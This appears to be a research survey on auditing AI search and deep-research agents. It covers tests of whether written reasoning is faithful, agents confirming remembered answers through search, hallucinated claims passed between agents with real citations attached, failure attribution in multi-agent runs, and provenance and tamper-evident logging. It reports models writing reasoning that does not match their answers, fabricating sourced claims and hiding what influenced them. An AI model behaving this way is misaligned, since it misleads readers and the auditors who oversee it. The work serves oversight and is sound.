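Khanzadeh concludes that the model answers factual questions from what it learnt in training rather than from the reasoning it writes out. Its answers to mathematics questions depended more on the written steps.

The description of the experiment mentions 500 questions, but the discussion refers to 30 traces with an overall violation rate of 76.7%. The rates in the table can't come from 30 traces with one alteration each, because 96% requires at least 23 traces, 92% at least 12 and 20% at least 5, for a total of at least 40. The description also doesn't mention a search tool for the agent, so the experiment concerns written reasoning in general and doesn't show what happens when the facts come from a search.

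The interpretation is also open to doubt because the agent could write new steps after the altered one. Khanzadeh reports that it often noticed the contradiction and returned to what it knew. If the agent wrote "That can't be right, because the evidence shows human influence" and then answered accordingly, the new reasoning could accurately explain the new answer. The agent has the most opportunity to correct itself in this way when the first step is altered.

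Reasoning also contains repetition. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering or removing a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, and attributes this to the model's ability to recover the answer from the other steps. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model ignored its reasoning as a whole. The same problem arises when two passages both name Demme and an auditor removes them one at a time.

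### Planting a whole line of reasoning

Replacing more of the reasoning reduces the problem of redundancy. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) placed a complete but flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They tested 12 open models on 7,186 problems and counted only cases where the planted argument opposed the model's original conclusion. A model passed if the planted argument changed its answer or the conclusion of its reasoning, and both the original and new outputs were coherent. A change of position counted as coherent only if the model identified what was wrong with the earlier reasoning.

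The models failed in 49.7% of cases. The most common fault was incoherence after the planted argument, such as reasoning towards one conclusion and then giving another without explanation. Qwen3-32B passed 73.3% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 27.5%. Mathematics was among the worst subjects, with 28.1% passing, although Khanzadeh found the reasoning most faithful there. The studies use different measures. Han and colleagues give no credit to a model that silently corrects a planted error, even if the error changed its later reasoning, whereas Khanzadeh compares only the answers.

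Under Han and colleagues' formula, a model also fails if it openly rejects the planted argument and returns to its original conclusion, because its conclusion has not changed. Some of the 49.7% may therefore be sensible behaviour, although Han and colleagues report that such failures were less common than incoherence.

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train search agents, seems to make the problem worse. Han and colleagues tested models after ordinary training on examples and again after reinforcement learning. The pass rate fell from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. The researchers suggest that this happens because the models are rewarded for format and correct answers, but not for keeping their reasoning consistent with their answers. This fits the low scores of Search-R1, which was also rewarded for format.

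### Cases in which the action follows the reasoning

In other experiments, written reasoning strongly affected agents' decisions. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent had to decide whether to move files, some of which were locked. The researchers wrote pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked, then gave the agent one history with the reasoning written for the other. The agent followed the reasoning rather than the history. When the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and changed the history, the agent changed its decision in at most two pairs. In a variant where the file's lock status changed during the history, Qwen3-8B moved a locked file in 39 pairs because the supplied reasoning treated the file as unlocked.

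Editing only the statements about the lock changed the action in just one pair. The agent apparently followed the conclusions and plan in the rest of the reasoning. An auditor who tested only those statements, as in Project Ariadne, might have concluded that the reasoning had no effect.

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested a model on 400 choices between two actions in ALFWorld, a simulated household. When the researchers inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action, the original model followed it in 81.75% of cases, and the trained model in 28.25%. The trained model still benefited from its own reasoning, since its accuracy fell from 86.50% to 80.75% without any. A model can thus resist a planted error and still use the reasoning it writes itself, so resistance alone is poor evidence that its written reasoning has no effect on its choices.

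Much of the disagreement is probably because models need written reasoning for some tasks and not for others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier tests in which models based their answers on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, but also work that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. GPT-4o doesn't need written steps to recall the causes of climate change, but a small model may need them to keep track of which file is locked. For the Oscar question, a model may not need to write out its reasoning about who directed a famous film, even if it needs to write down which of forty directors it has already checked.

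Asking a model afterwards is unlikely to establish whether its written reasoning influenced its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts into a model's reasoning, such as an instruction, with a reason, to avoid mentioning Einstein. The thoughts influenced the output, but the models didn't acknowledge this.

### Deleting a search result

An auditor can also remove a search result instead of changing the agent's thoughts. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) did this in *Bridge Evidence* with an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B that could search Wikipedia up to four times per question. For 1,000 HotpotQA questions, they deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the agent from that point, keeping everything earlier the same.

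An agent was asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent used her name in its next query and found the party. The final answer might cite only the page about the party, so its citations could omit the passage the agent needed for the second search.

To score a document, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measure what its deletion does to the answer, to the quality of the next search and to the number of turns. With the ranges they observed, the score is

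score = (loss in answer + 1)/2 + (loss in next search + 1)/2 + (extra turns + 2)/5

A document whose deletion changes nothing scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, and a higher score means the document helped on balance. Of the 23,322 documents, 35.7% helped the agent but didn't improve the answer of a separate reader given one document and the question. Across all documents, how much a document helped the agent was almost uncorrelated with how much it helped the reader (−0.026).

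The 35.7% includes more than documents like the one about Lingle. If the only effect of deleting a document is that the agent takes one extra turn, the document scores 1.6 and counts as helpful, even though the answer is the same. HotpotQA questions also usually need two documents, so a reader given only one will often fail regardless of what that document contributes. Any change to a prompt can also alter what a model writes next, so some small effects are probably due to chance.

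The names in an agent's queries are separate evidence of how a document helps. Names that distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. An auditor can look for this pattern in an ordinary log. If "Linda Lingle" first appears in a search result and then in the next query, the result may well have prompted the query. If the name appeared in the agent's thoughts before it appeared in any result, the agent probably supplied it from memory.

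### Searching for an answer already held

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses this distinction to study how often search agents rely on what they already know. The researchers work at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company Xiaohongshu, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. They began with BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions meant to require long web searches, and ran three tests.

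MiniMax M2.5 was first tested without search tools, and it still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Because the model had four chances and the prompt encouraged educated guesses, this figure overstates what it could reliably answer from memory.

The researchers then gave the tools back but removed every document that supported the correct answer. They used a fixed document collection made for BrowseComp questions, so they knew which documents to remove. The average over six models fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. If the agents had simply trusted their memory, they should have done about as well as they did without tools.

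The researchers infer from this that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and go wrong when they find no confirmation. But some of the remaining documents looked relevant and weren't, so they may also have misled the agents. The instructions differed too, as the search prompt asked for careful cross-checking and the prompt without tools asked for a best guess. Under any of these explanations, the search results affected the answer. A search that confirms a remembered answer can therefore count as used in the causal sense, because the agent might have dropped the answer without that confirmation.

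The last test traced the origin of each query. If its key information first appeared in the agent's own reasoning, the researchers attributed the query to the model, and otherwise to a search result. More than half of all queries came from the model, for every model they examined, and the share rose to over 60% later in the runs. When a search did return a document that supported the answer, the agents made use of it less than a third of the time:

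| Model | Supporting evidence used after retrieval |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 32.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 30.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.7% |

"Used" here means that the evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. Like the Information-Think check, this measures what the agent wrote. It misses evidence that influenced the agent without being mentioned, and it may count evidence that the agent repeated but didn't need.

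A query that comes from the model can still be useful. For the Oscar question, an agent could search for who directed each Best Actor winner it remembers, and the results could supply the directors' names. But a log with 60 queries and 200 pages would look thorough even if the agent had forgotten several winners. If the agent had started with a list of directors in mind, the same log might show little more than a search for pages that agree with that list.

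The researchers wrote 335 new questions, called the LiveBrowseComp benchmark, to measure searching without this advantage. Each depends on an obscure fact published within the previous 90 days, such as a newly disclosed software flaw or a minor film release. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. GPT-5.4 fell from 72.1% to 43.2%, while DeepSeek v3.2 fell only from 51.4% to 37.6% and overtook several other models. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop.

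The researchers didn't repeat the query and evidence tests on the new questions, so the figures of more than half and less than a third apply only to the older ones. They did find that runs were longer on the new questions and that agents settled few of them in a few turns, whereas they had settled many BrowseComp questions that quickly. The new questions will also become less useful as models learn the facts in training. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) addresses this by having AI agents write its 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, from recent web pages, so its developers can replace old questions without human labour.

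An auditor can run the first test on a single disputed answer by asking the same model the question several times without tools. If the model names Jonathan Demme each time, the auditor can't tell from the log alone whether the agent learnt the answer by searching, though the searches may have confirmed it. If the model never names him, the answer more likely came from the search. The auditor needs the same version of the model, because a later one may have learnt the fact in training.

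### Summaries in place of reasoning

Many of these tests require the full text of the reasoning, and some require the ability to edit it. Providers of commercial models often withhold the raw reasoning and return a summary written afterwards. The summary can leave out a mistaken step, an answer recalled from memory or a doubt about a source. If it doesn't mention a page about Mendes that the agent read, an auditor can't tell whether the agent ignored the page or the summary omitted it. Running the VERITAS checks on a summary would partly measure how well the summary was written. A summary that hid a gap between two thoughts would make the run look more coherent than it was.

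Tests that alter the reasoning are harder still. Han and colleagues used open models for their main results because commercial services may verify a signature attached to the reasoning, which makes editing it harder. They tried supplying the altered reasoning in an ordinary message instead, but the models often treated it as the user's writing. Even full access to the reasoning may not be enough if it becomes less informative. OpenAI reported that reasoning was harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.

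An auditor without the raw reasoning can still compare the agent's queries with earlier results if the service returns both. If the service also lets the auditor supply the search tool, the auditor can block a page and repeat the question. The agent will start over, however, and may search differently for reasons unrelated to the blocked page, so the auditor would need several runs with the page and several without it to estimate the page's effect.

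## Reports assembled by several agents

Many deep research systems split a question among several agents, each with its own prompt and often its own language model. A claim in the final report may have passed through three or four agents, and the one that wrote it may never have opened the cited page. An auditor who finds an unsupported claim has to work out which agent introduced it before anyone can fix the cause.

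### How the agents divide the work

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open systems: AI-Q from Nvidia, MS-Agent from ModelScope, and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 these were the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench. They share most of the following roles:

- A planner turns the question into an outline. For the Oscar question, it might list the winners, their directors and the directors' nationalities.
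- A searcher shortens the pages that a search engine returns, by copying snippets from them or writing a summary.
- A researcher turns the searcher's output into notes with citations.
- An orchestrator hands out the tasks and assembles the final report from the notes.

MS-Agent's orchestrator writes the plan itself before any search, and a separate reporter drafts the chapters. The system's notes carry internal codes such as 02e74b, which later agents have to convert to web addresses. They sometimes don't, so some final reports cite codes that mean nothing to a reader.

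### Testing one agent against its own input

The usual citation check compares a sentence in the report with the page it cites. Hirsch and colleagues instead compare each agent's sentence with what that agent received. They assume that the input was correct, so they don't blame an agent for a mistake it inherited. An agent passes if it writes only what its input supports, relies only on input that has citations, and passes those citations on. A language model, GPT-5 mini, checks this in five steps:

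1. It copies out every stretch of the input that supports the sentence. If these stretches together don't support the whole sentence, the sentence is a *hallucination*.
2. It works out which citations belong to each stretch, since a citation may be a sentence or a paragraph away.
3. It drops the stretches that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *reliance on uncited input*.
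4. It works out which citations belong to the sentence itself. If there are none, the sentence is an *uncited output*.
5. It keeps only the stretches whose citations all appear with the sentence too. If these don't support the sentence, it has *insufficient citations*.

The test stops at the first failure, so a sentence gets at most one label. For example, a researcher's notes might state that Jonathan Demme directed Tom Hanks in *Philadelphia* (citing page A), that Demme was American (citing page B), and that he directed Anthony Hopkins in *The Silence of the Lambs* (with no citation).

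| Orchestrator's sentence | Citations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Demme won an Oscar for *Philadelphia*. | A | Hallucination |
| Demme directed Anthony Hopkins. | A | Reliance on uncited input |
| Demme directed Tom Hanks. | None | Uncited output |
| Demme, an American, directed Tom Hanks. | A | Insufficient citations |
| Demme, an American, directed Tom Hanks. | A, B | No mistake |

If a note cites two pages for one fact and the orchestrator keeps only one, the sentence can fail the last step even if that page supports the fact by itself.

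The test for a copied snippet is simpler and checks whether the full page supports it. A snippet can fail even when every word is copied correctly, because removing the surrounding text can change its meaning.

### An invented claim in three agents' texts

Hirsch and colleagues trace an error in the report backwards, starting by testing the orchestrator's sentence. If it passes, they follow the supporting passages to the agent that wrote them and test that agent's sentence the same way. They stop when an agent's sentence fails or when they reach a web page.

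In one AI-Q run, the searcher summarised articles about a new United States Space Force office for the region between the Earth and the Moon. It wrote that the office would put its tracking data into joint databases and share it with civilian users, a claim found in none of the articles. The researcher repeated the claim in its notes and attached the addresses of two of the articles. The orchestrator shortened the claim to a mention of plans to add tracking data to shared databases, and cited three articles.

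The researcher and the orchestrator both pass the test because the claim was in their input. Only the searcher fails, because it hallucinated the claim. A reader of the report sees links to real articles that don't contain the claim.

The same invention could have led to any of the other three errors. If the orchestrator had left out the links, its sentence would be an uncited output. If it had kept only one of the researcher's two links, the sentence would have insufficient citations. If the researcher had supplied no links and the orchestrator had used the claim anyway, the error would be reliance on uncited input. In each case, the trace would stop at the orchestrator before reaching the searcher's invention.

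Shortening can also make a fabrication harder to notice. In another run, a researcher made up a procedure for scheduling computing capacity on Google's Kubernetes service, including command options that aren't in the cited documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a general recommendation and kept the link. A reader could have tried the commands and found that they didn't work, but the general recommendation is harder to test.

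### Error rates by agent

Hirsch and colleagues ran the three systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. They sampled up to ten sentences or snippets per agent from each task, for a total of 110 to 200 per agent. The table shows the share of these that contained a mistake.

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
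| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | No such agent | 61.6% | No such agent |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q summarizes all the results of a search at once, while the other two systems summarize one page at a time. But the systems also use different models, and MS-Agent passes short pages on unchanged, which gives it fewer chances to make mistakes. The study can't show how much each of these differences contributed.

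Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes of AI-Q's researcher but only 31% of its orchestrator's. Hirsch and colleagues suggest this is because the orchestrator runs on a much stronger model. In TrajectoryKit, which uses one small model throughout, most of each agent's mistakes are hallucinations. This comparison is only suggestive, since nobody ran the same system with the models swapped.

In the final reports, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Hirsch and colleagues traced the unsupported sentences back and attributed 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to the orchestrator, 14.8% to the researcher and 0.4% to the searcher. The orchestrator's share was 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit.

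AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences but accounted for surprisingly few of the errors in the reports. The orchestrator may have left out many of the bad sentences. The method also lowers the researcher's share, because it attributes each error to the last agent that made a mistake, not the first. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, only the orchestrator's mistake counts. The 84.7% figure is therefore a good guide to where a developer could have caught the errors, but it probably overstates how many began with the orchestrator.

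To check the method, two annotators labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The method's labels matched the final human labels for 76% of the sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the first two annotators. With 50 sentences, the 76% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The annotators judged only sentences from final reports, so the check covers the orchestrator but not the searcher or the researcher. A trace through three agents relies on a correct verdict for each, so it is probably less reliable than any single verdict.

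### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 tasks. The first removed the researcher's own text from its notes, leaving only the snippets already included at the end. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use information without citations.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
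| Snippets only | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

The quality score of the reports hardly changed. Both repairs raised recall by about five points, but the standard errors of the recall figures are 3.2 to 4.1 points, so chance could explain the gains. It's encouraging that two different changes had similar effects, although both comparisons use the same baseline.

The instruction did change which mistakes the orchestrator made. Uncited outputs fell from 48% to 13% of its errors in the final reports. Citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so the other two kinds together must have risen from about 22% to 47%. The orchestrator may now attach one citation to sentences it used to leave uncited, even when they need two.

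*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) independently supports the idea behind the snippet repair. It tested agents that had to pass on rules they had worked out themselves. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and it disappeared when the agents wrote each summary from the original record.

### What the log has to contain

This kind of tracing requires the full input and output of every agent, not just the messages that appear in the final conversation. In AI-Q, a researcher agent can send its notes directly to the orchestrator or save them in a file. The log therefore has to record which agent last wrote each file so that an auditor can tell whose text the orchestrator read.

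The log should also include the pages as the system retrieved them. With these, Hirsch and colleagues could check claims without downloading the pages again, and could discard cited addresses the system had never retrieved. They couldn't test TrajectoryKit's search snippets because they didn't have the full pages. TrajectoryKit's researcher agents also wrote notes without citation markers, so Hirsch and colleagues treated every sentence as citing all the pages that the agent had found, which could hide citation errors.

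Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much a record of agents' inputs helps identify the source of a failure. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the responsible agent and step in each. An automated method with the full record named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Removing only the inputs reduced step accuracy to 19%, so the missing inputs accounted for most of the drop in step accuracy.

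These figures assume that the method is given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy with the full record was 59.1% for agents and 26.1% for steps. An auditor of a research report will often not have the correct answer.

A system can also store the links between claims and evidence as it writes, which would spare an auditor from reconstructing some of them. In *VeriTrace* (2026), a planning step attaches two to five evidence records to each claim before the writing agent receives it, and the agent's citations point to those records. Rasheed and colleagues propose storing conflicts between sources in the same way and checking the links during writing. Because a model chooses the evidence in *VeriTrace*, an auditor still has to check that the evidence supports the claim.

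### Closed products

A reader with only the finished report can still check its citations. If a cited page doesn't support a sentence but another page in the report's list does, the product probably attached the wrong citation. But the reader can't tell from the report alone which agent was responsible. If a sentence has no citation, an agent may have hallucinated it, left out its citation or relied on uncited input.

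Some products also display their progress while they work. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) used these displays to reconstruct runs of five commercial products and one open system. Their software extracted the text and links from the web page and sorted them into rounds of planning, searching and summarising. They treat the result as a substitute for the real log, since it contains only what the provider chose to display. Grok, for instance, did not show its planning.

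When a cited page didn't support a claim, Zhan and colleagues checked the other pages that the run had retrieved. They called the claim misattributed if one of these pages supported it and fabricated if none did. For Gemini, 11.0% of all claims were fabricated and another 11.0% were misattributed. For OpenAI's product, the figures were 14.6% and 7.5%. If a product read a page without displaying it, the method could count a misattributed claim as fabricated. The rates are also weak evidence about ordinary use, because the 100 test questions were selected or written to provoke such errors, and 25 of them had no answer.

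In the Gemini and OpenAI runs, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the run. An auditor with limited time should therefore probably start at the beginning of a run rather than with the final draft.

### Finding the responsible step in long runs

Researchers have also studied the related problem of identifying which step caused an agent or a group of agents to fail at a task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs. According to Chen and colleagues, at least 21% of these runs lack the information needed to identify the cause reliably, because the logs contain only the agents' outputs.

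Studies usually report two scores. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method names the exact step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent. Agent accuracy is the coarser measure, since one agent may act many times in a run (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). On Who&When, *FALAT* (2026) reports a step accuracy of 46.0% for runs of at most ten steps by automatically designed systems, and 29.1% for runs by hand-designed systems. Agent accuracy was slightly higher for the hand-designed systems (73.0%, against 68.0%).

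The step that caused an error is harder to find in longer runs. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, asked 13 models to find the step that led to a wrong but plausible answer. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in 41.1% of cases. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more. These scores may be lower than on typical runs, because the researchers removed runs on which four models, including these two, had agreed. Longer runs may also contain several independent errors, as in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which uses 486 customer service and software runs, some with about 120 steps.

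A method can score well without using the contents of the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always names the last step, and it was right 96% of the time on one set of customer service tasks. Fixed rules do worse on Who&When, where always naming the first step is right for 16% of the automatically designed systems and always naming the last is right for 12% of the hand-designed ones. The best published scores they list for these two groups are 52% and 28%, so those methods do seem to use information from the logs.

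It is also unclear which step should be blamed for an error. Suppose a research agent wrongly writes that Sam Mendes is American, and a fact-checking agent lets it pass. *AgentHallu* would blame the research agent, because it looks for the earliest step whose correction would have produced the right answer. Chen and colleagues would blame the fact-checking agent, because the mistake was recoverable until then. Even with the same instructions, experts often disagree. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the faulty steps in 289 runs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, whether a step counted as a mistake depended on whether the expert thought the agents should have searched the web before writing code.

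Rerunning the system from a suspected step can settle some of these disagreements, but in the study by Chen and colleagues it raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. Many failures have no decisive step. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer service runs, they found an action that made success impossible in only 66 of them (11.1%). In the others, the agent gave up while it could still have completed the task.

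## Records that an auditor can rely on

An auditor looking for the faulty step in a run depends on a log written by someone else, usually the system's developer or operator. Developers keep logs to fix their own software, so they can leave fields unexplained and ask a colleague when something is missing. An auditor needs a log whose terms have fixed meanings, and some reason to believe that nobody changed it after the run.

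### A retrieval step in PROV

W3C, the organisation that maintains the web's technical standards, has a general vocabulary for such records, called PROV. According to Dublin Core, W3C published the twelve PROV documents on 30 April 2013, and four of them are W3C Recommendations. The central document, *PROV-DM*, describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a query or a document. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent is responsible for what happened and can be a person, an organisation or a program, so the word is much broader here than in "search agent".

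For the Oscar question, a slightly simplified PROV record of one search might look like this:

```
entity(query1,  [text="Philadelphia 1993 film director"])
entity(page7,   [title="Jonathan Demme", version="2026-09-30"])
entity(result1, [start=840, end=1310])
activity(search1, 2026-10-06T10:01:00, 2026-10-06T10:01:01)
agent(searchtool, [version="3.2"])

used(search1, query1)
used(search1, page7)
wasGeneratedBy(result1, search1)
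wasDerivedFrom(result1, page7)
wasAssociatedWith(search1, searchtool)
```

The first five lines declare the things involved, and the other five describe how they are related. The returned text is a separate entity from the page because the page existed before the search and may change after it. An auditor can see which version of the page the text came from and where on the page it appeared.

A developer could add `wasDerivedFrom(answer1, result1)` for the final answer. This would mean that the system produced the answer from the passage, which is true even if the system misread the passage. PROV has no relation for support or contradiction. Wang and colleagues point out that those relations compare the content of two texts, whereas PROV records how things came about.

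A shared vocabulary also doesn't guarantee that people use it in the same way. *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* (Aryan and Ekaputra, 2026) includes a short PROV trace of a programming agent that uses `wasAssociatedWith` to link each action to the run it belongs to. PROV reserves the second place in that relation for an agent, so standard software would treat the run as the responsible party. The trace also uses `wasInformedBy` to link each action to the one before it. Aryan and Ekaputra call this a causal chain, but the links establish only the order of the actions, and an action can follow another without depending on it.

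Their system is still useful for explaining why something did not happen, which ordinary logs do badly. When a rule blocks an action, the software records the refusal, the reason and the rule's identifier, and a prepared query retrieves them. If a search agent never opened a page about Robert Zemeckis because a filter had blocked the site, such a record would explain why he was missing from the answer. It can't explain why an agent never attempted a search. Median query times ranged from 13 to 31 milliseconds on traces from one small programming task. Aryan and Ekaputra have not yet measured how accurately the queries reconstruct what the agent did.

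### What PROV-AGENT adds

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to agents that run on language models. It represents each model call as an activity that uses a prompt and a model and generates a response. The model's entry includes its name, provider and settings. Each tool execution is also an activity, and the record links it to the model calls that informed it. The same graph includes ordinary steps such as simulations, so an auditor can trace an output back through responses and prompts to the original data.

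A developer captures this by marking each tool with one line of code and sending calls to the model through a wrapper. The wrapper copies the prompt and response, so the record doesn't depend on the model's account of its own work. The first implementation records only an identifier and a name for the agent, although the format can also hold the versions of the model and its tools.

The example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several possible settings, another program scores them, and an agent running on GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice goes into the prompt for the next layer, so a mistake at layer 40 can affect every layer after it. With the graph, an engineer could start from a defect and work back to the prompt and scores behind each choice. Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. It demonstrates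 the record on only this workflow, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

Souza and colleagues want the graph to show which input data led an agent to a particular decision. When a language model makes the decision, the graph can only narrow this down to the contents of the prompt. The format also represents the whole response as one node. If an answer names forty directors, the claim about Demme has no node of its own that a developer could link to the passage about him.

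### What OpenTelemetry records by default

Many companies already monitor their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines how to name and format the details of model calls, tool calls and retrievals. The conventions are marked "Development", so they may still change.

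| What an auditor would want | Treatment in the conventions |
|---|---|
| That a retrieval took place, and from which data source | Required, the source where applicable |
| The model requested and the model that answered | Required if available, and recommended |
| The text of the search query | Only if the developer opts in |
| An identifier and a score for each retrieved document | Only if the developer opts in |
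| The full prompt and answer | Only if the developer opts in, and the software may truncate them |
| The version of a document and the position of the passage | No standard attribute |
| Which claim rests on which document | No standard attribute |

Recording both model names helps, because a request for "gpt-4" might go to the version "gpt-4-0613". But with the default settings, the log of the Oscar question could show that the system searched a film database, called a model twice and used 3,000 tokens, yet leave out the question, the passages and the names in the answer. An auditor could use such a log to find out why the service was slow, but it would be almost no help in finding out why the answer includes Sam Mendes.

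The closest thing to a judgement of support is the group of evaluation attributes in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*. They hold the name of a test (such as relevance), a score and an explanation. A developer could write in the explanation that page D doesn't give Mendes's nationality, but another program couldn't reliably connect this free text to the claim or the page. OpenTelemetry has since moved these attributes to a separate repository, so the list may have changed.

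### Four measures of auditability

In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed a format that contains the missing link. It is a graph of sources, reasoning steps and claims, with edge types such as *supports* and *contradicts*. Each *supports* edge has a strength from 0 to 1, which an entailment model can supply. They also proposed four measures of how auditable a report is, which they call the Auditable Autonomous Research standard.

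The measures are:

provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to sources / all claims

provenance soundness = citations whose strength exceeds a threshold / all citations

contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the system reports / all conflicts between its sources

audit effort = average time an expert needs to verify a claim, over a sample of claims

The four-sentence answer used earlier to explain citation recall can serve as an example. The strengths below are invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

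| Claim | Cited pages and strength of support |
|---|---|
| Jonathan Demme directed Tom Hanks in *Philadelphia*. | A: 0.95, B: 0.05 |
| Robert Zemeckis, an American, directed Hanks in *Forrest Gump*. | B: 0.45, C: 0.30 |
| Sam Mendes, an American, directed Kevin Spacey in *American Beauty*. | D: 0.40 |
| Steven Spielberg directed Daniel Day-Lewis in *Lincoln*. | None |

Three of the four claims have a path to some source, so coverage is 75%. Only one of the five citations exceeds the threshold, so soundness is 20%. Soundness here is citation precision under the strict rule, so the combined support from pages B and C again doesn't count.

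Suppose the system also retrieved two pages that list Mendes as British, one that lists him as American, and two that give different years for an award. The measure counts each pair of conflicting sources as one conflict, so there are two conflicts about Mendes and one about the award. If the answer mentions only the conflict about the award, transparency is 1/3, or 33%. If an expert needs 2, 3, 6 and 9 minutes to verify the four claims, audit effort is 20/4 = 5 minutes.

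It is unclear whether anyone has applied all four measures to a working agent. Rasheed and colleagues illustrate them with a constructed question about whether retrieval improves accuracy, but they explain the results inconsistently. They give a system a soundness of 0.25. In the illustration's caption, they explain this as one valid citation out of four, which fits the formula. In the text, they explain it as one claim out of four with a complete path, although the example has only three claims. The illustration also has two contradictions, each between a source and a claim, whereas the formula counts contradictions between sources.

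Measuring coverage also requires defining a complete path. In the same example, Rasheed and colleagues count only the one valid claim towards coverage. If a path must pass the soundness threshold to be complete, coverage of the Oscar answer is 25% instead of 75%.

Some of the measures also reward the wrong behaviour. A system can improve its transparency score by searching less, because a conflict counts only if the system retrieved both sources. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort automatically from the number of steps and sources in a claim's path. The Spielberg claim has no path, so this estimate would rank it as the easiest to verify, even though an auditor would have to find a source for it.

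Rasheed and colleagues also set the general condition that independent reviewers be able to verify the claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, using only the report, the graph and the cited sources. A system fails if reviewers have to rerun anything. This is reasonable for checking whether a source supports a claim, which reviewers can judge by reading. But it rules out ablation, the main way of testing whether the system used the source.

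### Chaining the entries of a log

Even a log with all these links could have been fabricated afterwards. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish a record's origin (whether the software, a later judge or the model itself made the entry) from its assurance (whether anyone could have changed the entry since).

A hash chain makes later changes to entries detectable by computing a short code for each entry from its text and the previous entry's code. A toy version can use the names in three entries. Each name's value is the sum of its letters' positions in the alphabet, so "Demme" is 4 + 5 + 13 + 13 + 5 = 40. Each new code is the last three digits of 7 times the previous code plus this value.

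| Entry | Value of the name | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for Hanks | 53 | 7 × 0 + 53 = 53 | 053 |
| 2. Passage about Demme | 40 | 7 × 53 + 40 = 411 | 411 |
| 3. Answer: Demme | 40 | 7 × 411 + 40 = 2,917 | 917 |

Suppose the operator later changes the second entry to a passage about Mendes, whose name has the value 60. The second code becomes 7 × 53 + 60 = 431, and the third becomes 7 × 431 + 40 = 3,057, or 057. An auditor who received the code 917 on the day of the run can tell that the log has changed.

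The auditor must have received that code, because an operator who holds the only copy can change the entry, recalculate the codes and present a consistent chain that ends in 057. Operators can avoid suspicion of this by publishing the last code or depositing it with someone else soon after the run. They also need a much better formula than this one, which gives the same code for any rearrangement of the letters in "Demme". Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

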